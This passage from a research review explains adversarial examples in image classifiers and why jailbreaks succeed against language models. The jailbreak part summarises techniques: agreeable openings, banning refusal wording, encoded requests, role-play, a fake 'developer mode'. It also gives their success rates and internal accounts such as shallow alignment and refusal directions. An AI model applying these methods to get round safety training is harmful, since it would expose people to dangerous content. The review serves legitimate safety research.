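In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas on five sets of medical images. They repeated the experiment with mislabelled images and random targets, and the new networks did well above chance on all five sets. On one set of tissue images, the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. With random targets, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described. Still, the results matched what the account predicted for a kind of image that nobody had used in forming it.

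They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. On unaltered tissue images, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained network 76.08%. After blurring, noise, compression and similar damage, the ordinary network fell to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network scored 45.78%. The adversarially trained network also did better on three of the other four sets. So relying less on non-robust features can help against accidental changes, though the result for fog shows that the benefit depends on the type of change.

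Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a harder test of whether these features are useful for anything except sorting images into labelled classes. They built CIFAR10 images that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, although non-robust features worked well when the network had labels.

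Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits the scope of the original account without contradicting it, since Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature's usefulness by its agreement with the label. But it does undermine the idea that the features are simply in the data, available to any learner, because a feature's usefulness to a network also depends on what the network is trained to do.

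### Telling bugs from features

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, the next thing to find out is how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged the copies' answers. They then calculated

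$$J = \frac{\text{difference between the copies' answers to the original and the altered image}}{\text{usual difference between their answers to ordinary images of the two classes}} .$$

A score near 1 means the change from dog to frog affects the copies about as much as the difference between an actual dog and an actual frog. A score near 0 means the change hardly affects the copies, so the weakness is specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

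The measure defines a bug largely by its failure to transfer, so using it as evidence that bugs don't transfer would be circular. Crawford and colleagues therefore also looked for a difference that the definition does not guarantee. Developers often randomly flip, crop, slightly rotate and recolour training images, which encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive these changes. A pattern the network learned from the data should therefore also survive them in an attacked image.

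They made both kinds of example at a budget of 16/255 and then applied the random changes. Examples from ordinary attacks kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer, using Nakkiran's method, kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the true label.

How often an ordinary attack exploits a bug depends on the budget. These are Crawford and colleagues' results for an ordinary CIFAR10 network, counting only the attacks that succeeded:

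| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

About half of the successful attacks were clearly bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at the usual budget of 8/255. When Nakkiran searched for bugs at that larger budget, he found one for nearly every image, so they were still there. An ordinary attack follows the gradient, which mostly leads to reversing a useful feature once the budget is large enough. The table shows which weakness the attack exploits, and a different attack could exploit the other.

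The best evidence for two separate causes is a training method that affects only one of them. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that its loss stays low even if its parameters change slightly. At an attack budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of clear bugs from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1%. But the average change needed to manipulate the network's features stayed at 0.013 (about 3/255), while adversarial training raised it to 0.051 (about 13/255). Once the budget reached 5/255, the network trained with sharpness-aware minimization was as vulnerable as the ordinary one.

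Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the images that were supposed to contain only robust features. A network trained on them kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Li and colleagues had seen a similar gap and concluded that robust features alone might not be enough for a robust network. However, most successful attacks on this network at 8/255 exploited features, so the more likely reason is that it learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them. Removing such features from the data is harder than the 2019 experiment suggested.

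All these measurements come from small photographs and pictures of house numbers. Crawford and colleagues expect real examples to lie on a continuous scale between the two kinds, and they expect their measure to be unreliable when training runs differ a lot.

### Whether the dispute is over

The original question of whether adversarial examples are bugs or features is largely moot, because an attacker can find both in the same network at the same budget, and each responds to a different change in training. Ilyas and colleagues had called the vulnerability a direct result of sensitivity to useful features, which invited a stronger reading that they later disowned. But their practical prediction in 2019, that fixing bugs would leave networks vulnerable, held up when sharpness-aware minimization fixed the bugs and the networks were still vulnerable.

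The experiment with mislabelled images also looks settled. Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule. Treating all adversarial examples as accidents of one training run cannot explain these results.

Researchers agree less on how the explanations fit together. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists geometry, local linearity and non-robust features as candidate explanations, and adds another. They may be compatible, since geometry and local linearity describe how small changes can have large effects, while the feature account gives a reason why training makes a network sensitive to particular changes.

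Researchers also disagree about how non-robust features behave when nobody is attacking. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.00% of them, as expected if non-robust features help. But only the robust network was right on another 4.28%. Removing fine detail from these photographs corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's mistakes on them. The researchers take this as a sign that non-robust features had caused those mistakes.

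Some of that recovery may come from how they chose the photographs. The ordinary network got every one of them wrong, so disturbing them could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group, but about as many others took their place. That would also happen if many of the photographs were close calls for the network.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the usual idea of a feature as a pattern that works by itself. When they moved the fine detail from a misread photograph to a different one, the network gave the second photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Whatever misled the network depended on the rest of the image.

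Nobody has yet said what most non-robust features are. Researchers can show that a network uses them, reverse them and train the network to rely on them less, but "non-robust feature" remains close to the filler terms that Craver warns about. Goh visualised a few for linear models, which Engstrom and colleagues welcomed as a first step. Identifying them in deep networks requires looking at how the networks store features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features and have less superposition as a result.

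## Explaining adversarial examples by how networks store concepts

The linear account left open why training gives a network weights that let many tiny changes add up. One answer is that the network has more concepts to store than dimensions to store them in. A layer of 20 neurons has 20 dimensions, so at most 20 concepts can have directions at right angles to one another. If the task requires 100 concepts, the network can store them all only by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few concepts are present at once. Researchers also call these concepts features, meaning directions inside the network rather than the patterns in the data that Ilyas and colleagues called features.

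### How overlaps add up to a false signal

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores "wheel" as (1, 0) and "grass" as (0, 1). A third concept, "cat", has to overlap with at least one of them. The network reads a concept by projecting the layer's activity onto that concept's direction. If "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), a picture of grass with no cat in it produces a cat reading of 0.8.

In a larger layer, the overlaps can be much smaller. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 40 other concepts, and the network filters out any cat reading below 0.5. An ordinary picture might contain three of the 40 at full strength, which produces a harmless false reading of 0.3. An attacker who can change each concept by only 0.2 can raise all 40 at once and produce a false reading of 40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the cutoff.

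In general, let $v_i$ be the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be how strongly the concept is present. The reading for concept $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j) .$$

The sum is the interference from all the other concepts. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with overlaps in place of weights. Ordinary training keeps the interference small on natural pictures, but doesn't limit it for combinations of concepts that never occur in them.

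### Experiments on toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of concept values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) .$$

Without superposition, the weights that connect the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number, and each ε lets an attacker change that output through another input.

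The networks packed in more concepts when the concepts appeared more rarely in the data. Elhage and colleagues attacked each network with changes a tenth as long as the average input. They first tried to find attacks by following the gradient, but this worked badly when the concepts were very rare, because the outputs were zero about 99% of the time. So they calculated the best attacks from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of concepts per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because there are compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve it.

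*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated the experiment with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions and a more general attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged the concepts in opposite pairs. Making concepts rarer changes the data as well as the network, which could have confounded the result. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer concepts should, if anything, have made the networks look more robust, because the attacker has fewer active outputs to change.

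In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of concepts per dimension. Of the two networks compared closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between concepts as the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of concepts probably matters as well as their number.

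*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* describes a similar network in which 30 of the 100 concepts had strong values and the other 70 had weak ones. The weak concepts stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, even in settings where ordinary training dropped none. This result fits the feature account, but the settings nearly guarantee it. When a tenth of the concepts are present, the attacker's budget is roughly 0.9, while no weak concept ever exceeds 0.2. An attack of that size can overwrite any weak concept, so there is little benefit in storing it.

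### Why attacks transfer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which each input lists evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right one. The network had to compress the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

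For such a network, the best change $d$ for moving an input from class $s$ towards class $t$ follows from the weights:

$$d \propto W_e^{T}(w_t - w_s) .$$

Here $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. Projected gradient descent found almost the same changes by searching. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0.

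Rotating all the directions together leaves the best attack the same, because only the angles between them matter. Two networks should therefore share weaknesses to the extent that they arrange their classes at the same angles. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together:

- With independent classes, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time.
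- With classes that appeared in pairs, attacks transferred 33% of the time.
- With classes in a fixed circular order, where neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

This refines Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that attacks transfer because networks learn similar features. The networks in the first group had all learned the same classes from the same kind of data, yet attacks hardly transferred between them.

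When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions settled at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the layer fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The added difficulty of telling more classes apart can't be the main reason for the drop, because accuracy under attack was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though a network may also be vulnerable without it.

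### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a full-size network, so researchers can only estimate the amount of superposition, not set it. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested only whether changing a network's robustness changes its superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that had undergone different strengths of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The rebuilding worked better for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries than unaltered ones, with averages of 351 and 126 in the last stage.

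Better rebuilding could have other causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, note that nobody has tested them. A different estimate even gave the opposite answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly the activity was spread over the dictionary. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activity, the effective number of concepts is

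$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i} .$$

$F$ is 4 when four entries are equally active, and it falls towards 1 as a single entry comes to dominate. Adversarial training raised $F$ to as much as twice its starting value in simple two-class tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. In ResNet18, it cut $F$ by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds concepts as a defence, while one without it has to drop some.

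So the prediction that robustness always comes with less superposition fails, at least on this measure. That doesn't prove superposition is harmless, because the added concepts might overlap in ways that are hard for an attacker to exploit. The measure also depends on how well the autoencoder works. Bereska and colleagues list direct interventions on superposition as future work.

The nearest thing to such an intervention is another experiment by Stevinson and colleagues. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of an image network and varied its width. This controls how much the directions of the ten CIFAR10 classes overlap, though not how the network stores concepts in earlier layers. They then checked whether the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the true one and the target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the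 score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". These are their results at a budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Correlation between overlaps and attack's side effects | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the form of the attack very well when the layer is narrow. But giving every class its own dimension hardly made the network more robust. It kept 15% of its original accuracy under attack, compared with 20% for the most crowded version. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under ordinary image damage, such as blur, fell as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack stayed flat. They take this as evidence that lost capacity does not explain the vulnerability. The flat accuracy under attack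 also counts against overlap between classes as the main cause in these networks. Without that overlap, attacks evidently exploit something else, possibly superposition in earlier layers.

Nobody has yet varied superposition throughout a full-size network and measured how its robustness changes. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

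### The objection from wide and deep networks

Critics also argue that the account doesn't fit the evidence on network shape. If narrow layers force more superposition, a deep, narrow network should be easier to fool than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of parameters. In experiments from 2022, the shallow, wide networks were easier to fool.

Defenders reply that the account does not imply this, because two networks that learn the same concepts with the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Critics answer that if a thin layer and a wide one carry the same information about a picture, the thin layer must still hold more information per neuron. They add that the answer depends largely on whether one defines superposition for a single layer or for a whole network.

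The defenders' reply seems fair, since a deep network can spread its concepts over many layers and need not store all of them in each. But it also makes the account harder to test, because a layer's width no longer indicates how crowded it is. A more serious objection from the critics is that an attacker has more concepts to exploit in a network that has learned more of them, so vulnerability could rise with the number of concepts even if overlap were not the cause. The transfer experiment helps answer this objection because it changed the arrangement of the classes and kept their number the same, but it did so only in a toy model.

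### Everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, leave the inside of the network alone and study the set of all images that it confidently assigns to a class. They sample this set as follows:

1. Start from an image of pure random noise.
2. Change the image in the direction that most increases the network's probability for "cat".
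3. Return any colour value that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat until the network is more than 90% sure that the image is a cat.
5. Start again from new noise, until there are enough samples.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the effective dimension is

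$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots} .$$

Ten directions with equal variance give 10²/10 = 10. If one direction has variance 8 and two others have 1 each, the result is 100/66, or about 1.5, because 80% of the variance lies along one direction.

The effective dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR10 network. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on the distances between neighbouring samples. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, filled about as many dimensions for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The samples from all these networks looked like noise.

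Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so a photograph of a dog always has something nearby that the network calls a cat. They make the idea precise for an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a space with $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

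$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term counts the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6 on average. For $D$ = 3,072 it is about 510 when $d$ is 10 and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060. The second term is the remaining distance if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In total, they put the fall at about 500 to about 50.

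However, an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR10 image by a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so an image at a squared distance of 50 would be safe. The ellipsoid illustrates the trend, but the case for real networks has to be based on measurements.

### Correlation and cause

Salvatore and colleagues predicted from this account that more robust networks would have smaller sets. They measured 18 CIFAR10 networks from RobustBench and found that robust accuracy rose as the sets' effective dimension fell. ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension, so the result was a real test of the prediction. Even the most robust CIFAR10 networks had an effective dimension of about 250. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the smallest sets, with dimensions of 80 to 140, produced samples that people could recognise as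 deer, dogs and horses.

They also expected, and found, that random images lie farther from the sets with fewer dimensions. This is weaker support, because the sampling method links measured distance to measured dimension. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a slight change to the noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples keep nearly all of that variation. A short distance therefore tends to produce a high measured dimension, whatever the cause of the network's weakness.

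The 90% confidence threshold may also have exaggerated the main correlation. Ordinary networks often have at least 95% confidence in the photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones typically have only 60–70%. The same threshold therefore selects much more extreme images for a robust network, and those may well form a smaller set. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence could test this.

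The comparison with people has a similar problem. The figure of 10 to 20 describes only photographs, but people would call other images a cat too. They still see a cat after faint noise has changed every pixel, so the full set of images they would call a cat also extends in every direction, though only a little in most of them.

Nobody has reduced the dimension alone to see whether robustness follows, so adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and shrink the set as a side effect. A high dimension is not enough to make a network fragile. In Nakkiran's task of telling white images from black ones, a simple linear classifier withstands large changes to the images, even though it confidently calls any noise white if the noise is bright enough on average. The set of images it confidently calls white therefore extends in every dimension, but it lies far from the black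 images.

The claim that robustness requires a low dimension is harder to refute, but it seems to hold only loosely, since a network can evidently be considerably robust with a dimension a hundred times that of photographs. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had sets with dimensions of 1,397 to 3,016.

### Comparing the two accounts

Under the superposition account, researchers can use the angles between concepts to predict which change to an input will fool the network, which unrelated classes it will disturb and whether it will also work on another network. The dimension account makes none of these predictions, but it covers images that resemble nothing at all. It predicts that almost any patch of noise is close to an image that a network will confidently classify as a cat. The older arguments from geometry relied on the number of input values, which is the same in adversarially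 trained networks. The dimension account avoids this weakness because those networks have a lower effective dimension.

The superposition and dimension accounts could both be true, since the first describes the inside of the network and the second describes its answers. Superposition might even explain why the sets of images assigned to each class are so large. If many combinations of unrelated concepts add up to a false cat reading, each combination adds another kind of picture that the network calls a cat. Researchers could test this by measuring the effective dimension in the networks with a narrow final layer, where they control the overlap between classes. The two accounts make different predictions about a network that gives every concept its own direction but still calls most noise a cat. That network should be robust if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, but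 not if the dimension is.

Judged by the four tests of an explanation, the superposition account does very well in toy models, where it predicts individual attacks and where changing how crowded the concepts are changes the failures. Its record on real networks is mixed, since adversarial training sometimes increases the estimated number of concepts and the one direct intervention barely affected robustness. The dimension account passed a test of prediction on 18 real networks. It also has wider scope, with similar results for two data sets and for CLIP, but it has not been tested by intervention.

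No one has yet used either account to predict which defense would fail. The dimension account seems better suited to this, because researchers can measure the effective dimension without designing an attack for each defense. A high reported robust accuracy would be suspicious if the defense left the dimension near 3,072. However, Salvatore and colleagues left out every network that masks its gradients, because sampling would have taken far more computing. An early warning would have been most useful for those defenses.

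## Explaining why jailbreaks work

An attack on an image classifier makes it mislabel the image, whereas a jailbroken language model usually interprets the request correctly and is able to answer it. The attacker only has to get past the model's training to refuse. Explaining jailbreaks therefore requires explaining why that training works on some prompts and fails on others.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons jailbreaks work that researchers still cite. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other two goals. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like this one, and a refusal rarely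 follows such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model answers the request.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training contains, so it has abilities that safety training never covered. For example, it may be able to read a harmful request written in a standard computer encoding without having learned to refuse it.

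Wei and colleagues tried 30 kinds of prompt, including controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own safety tests, judged the replies by hand, and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. These are some of the success rates:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening required | 22% | 0% |
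| Neutral greeting required instead | 6% | 0% |
| Usual wording of refusals forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |

The controls are the best part of this experiment. The reversed rules never worked, though they should have worked about as well as the originals if any extra instruction were enough to confuse the model. The evidence about the opening phrase is weaker. On GPT-4, the agreeable phrase succeeded on 7 of the 32 requests and the neutral greeting on 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

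### Whether the two causes predict new jailbreaks

The scheme is useful for sorting jailbreaks but imprecise. Wei and colleagues put role-play under competing objectives, because it relies on detailed instructions and a prescribed opening, and put ciphers, translation and the splitting of sensitive words under mismatched generalization. But they attribute a ban on long words to competing objectives and a request for an unusual output format to mismatched generalization, though both are instructions about the form of the answer. An encoded answer seems to involve both causes, because encoding makes the reply unlike anything in the model's safety training and also changes the opening words that would normally lead into a refusal.

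Wei and colleagues used the two causes to build new attacks. They tested the best of these on 317 further requests they had not looked at beforehand. The combination in the table succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so the attacks were not tailored to the original 32 requests. But the combination exploits both causes at once, so its success can't show that either one is correct. A popular jailbreak from a public website, built without any such theory, succeeded on 86% of the same requests with GPT-4, though on none with Claude.

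When request and answer were both encoded, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies 91% of the time and harmful ones only 3% of the time, because it could not understand the encoding. GPT-4 understood it and gave harmful answers 34% of the time. If safety training automatically extended to every new ability, GPT-4 should have been at least as safe as the smaller model. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself.

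Claude v1.3 is close to a natural experiment. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack failed, and the model even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. The training had apparently taught the model to recognise one kind of attack, much as mismatched generalization implies.

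The scheme also predicts that a filter unable to decode a message will miss harmful content that the main model can read. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The prediction is specific enough to test because it identifies which filters should fail and on which inputs.

The two causes are not enough to predict which attack will work on which model. The theory gives no reason to expect a required opening to work on GPT-4 and fail on Claude v1.3. Anthropic's training may have covered this attack, but one can always explain an attack's success afterward by a gap in the training data, or its failure by good coverage. A proper test would add a particular kind of prompt to the safety training and check which attacks stop working. Wei and colleagues could not do this with the companies' models and describe their own confirmation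 as indirect.

Later researchers still treat the two causes as a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for particular failures are not well enough understood, and tries to refine the scheme using the kinds of language in a model's training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the reasoning that a combination should be less like anything in the safety training. But a combination may also put more pressure on the model to comply, which is the other cause.

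### Safety training that stops after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered a more specific account of what safety training does to a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

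$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\, p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

According to Qi and colleagues, safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a reply, though in principle it could change them all. They call this shallow safety alignment. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest follows because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. If something makes the reply start differently, the probabilities of the later tokens are nearly the same as they were before safety training.

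Researchers can measure this by comparing the trained model with its base model, the version that has only learned to continue text. If $p_t(w)$ and $q_t(w)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to token $w$ at position $t$, the divergence between them is

$$D_t = \sum_w p_t(w) \ln \frac{p_t(w)}{q_t(w)} .$$

Suppose a reply has only two possible openings, and the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time. The divergence at the first token is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If both models are equally unlikely to switch to a refusal once they have begun to comply, the divergence at that later point is zero. Qi and colleagues found the divergence concentrated at the start of the reply. They also made refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training, and this alone made it about as safe as a trained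 model.

Shallow alignment directly explains why requiring an opening phrase works, and it places the conflict that Wei and colleagues described at the start of the response. It is less helpful for encoded requests, where the model never starts to refuse, because it explains what follows an opening but not why the model produced that opening.

A model can also begin with a refusal and still comply. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes a reply in which the model declines, then answers in a second persona that the prompt had set up. The paper compares the first word of successful jailbroken replies with the first word of the refusal that the same request got without the jailbreak. The words matched in 102 of 1,018 cases for a Llama model and 82 of 1,504 for a Gemma model. So the openings usually differ, as shallow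 alignment implies, but a defense that checks only the opening would miss some successful attacks.

One response is to have the model write an assessment and a decision before it answers, as in *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow. The training changed the model's behaviour throughout the assessment and most of all near the decision, after which the trained and untrained models behaved similarly again. This approach removes the dependence on a fixed refusal phrase. But if an attacker misleads the model during its assessment, little in the rest of the reply is likely to stop it from complying.

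### The refusal direction

Other researchers look for the decision inside the model, before it writes anything. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. One can average these activations over many harmful requests, average them again over many harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \text{average activation on harmful requests} - \text{average activation on harmless requests} .$$

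The refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the difference between a layer's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number would matter. A new request at (4.5, 7) would look harmful by this measure. If a jailbreak moved the same request to (1.5, 7), it would look harmless.

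The direction can cause refusals as well as accompany them. Arditi and colleagues could make a model refuse by adding the direction to its activations in the middle layers at every position in the prompt, which can mean 50 to 200 tokens, according to Kumar and Ahuja. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it suggested that jailbreaks in general work simply by weakening the signal that would have triggered a refusal.

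But subtracting averages picks up every difference between the two sets of requests. Harmful requests might differ from harmless ones in topic and tone as well as in whether the model should answer them. So we can know that a direction influences refusal without knowing what it represents.

Later findings reviewed by Kumar and Ahuja make the simple explanation hard to maintain. Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions together controlled refusal better than a single one. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In an earlier study by Zou and colleagues, this happened in 90% of successful jailbreaks, so those jailbreaks can't have worked by hiding the harm from the model.

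A single direction could control refusal even if several earlier judgments feed into it. The direction would then be a good place to intervene, but explaining a particular jailbreak would also require knowing which of those judgments had changed.

### Restoring refusal one change at a time

Kumar and Ahuja set out to explain individual jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that a model refused and a jailbreak that got the same model to answer it. It looks for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the jailbreak fail:

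1. Match each token of the jailbreak to one in the refused request.
2. Take a dictionary of directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on one of the model's layers. Each direction is supposed to stand for a concept.
3. For every token and every concept, estimate how much closer the model would come to its original refusal if the concept were as strong as in the refused request.
4. Make the most promising change, leave everything else alone and recalculate the estimates.
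5. Repeat up to 20 times.

If $h_j$ and $h_o$ are the activations of matching tokens in the jailbreak and in the refused request, and $v$ is a concept's direction with length 1, each change replaces $h_j$ with

$$h_j - (v \cdot h_j)\,v + (v \cdot h_o)\,v .$$

For example, if a concept has a strength of 0.2 in the jailbreak and 1.7 in the refused request, the change raises it to 1.7. The estimates in step 3 use gradients because trying every possible change would take too long. Kumar and Ahuja checked the estimates on 28,000 changes and found a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects.

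On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes in an early layer restored refusal. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, often failed even after 20 changes. Three other models needed about 9 to 12 changes on average, in layers that varied by model. Kumar and Ahuja drew on 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. Of these attacks, 225 were usable for testing on Llama, though the caption to their main results lists only 50 as tested.

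Refusal counted as restored if the model's first token matched the first token of its original refusal. This measure is convenient but risky, because some jailbroken replies begin with the same word as a refusal. An automated judge also read the full replies to 50 Llama prompts after all 20 changes, and LOCA again did better than the other methods.

In Kumar and Ahuja's main example, the jailbreak told Llama that it was operating in a privileged developer mode, and the model gave instructions for obtaining illegal firearms. They restored refusal with two changes in a middle layer, strengthening a concept that normally responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to requests for computer code. They infer that the jailbreak had suppressed the model's signal of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming.

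This explanation is plausible and unusually concrete, but when the researchers repeated the analysis in an earlier layer, the last of five changes restored refusal by strengthening a concept associated with harmless questions. They suspect they misread the concept. A direction's label summarises the text that activates it, so the label can be wrong about what the direction does in a particular prompt.

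Kumar and Ahuja also matched the tokens of the two prompts at random, and LOCA worked about as well as before, which raises a bigger doubt. If it hardly matters which part of the refused request supplies the values, the changes may mostly add a general signal that the request should be refused. Kumar and Ahuja suggest something similar, that most tokens of the refused request carry safety information. LOCA would still have found a small set of changes sufficient for refusal, but that does not establish that the jailbreak succeeded because it disturbed those particular concepts.

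### Attention heads that favour continuing or refusing

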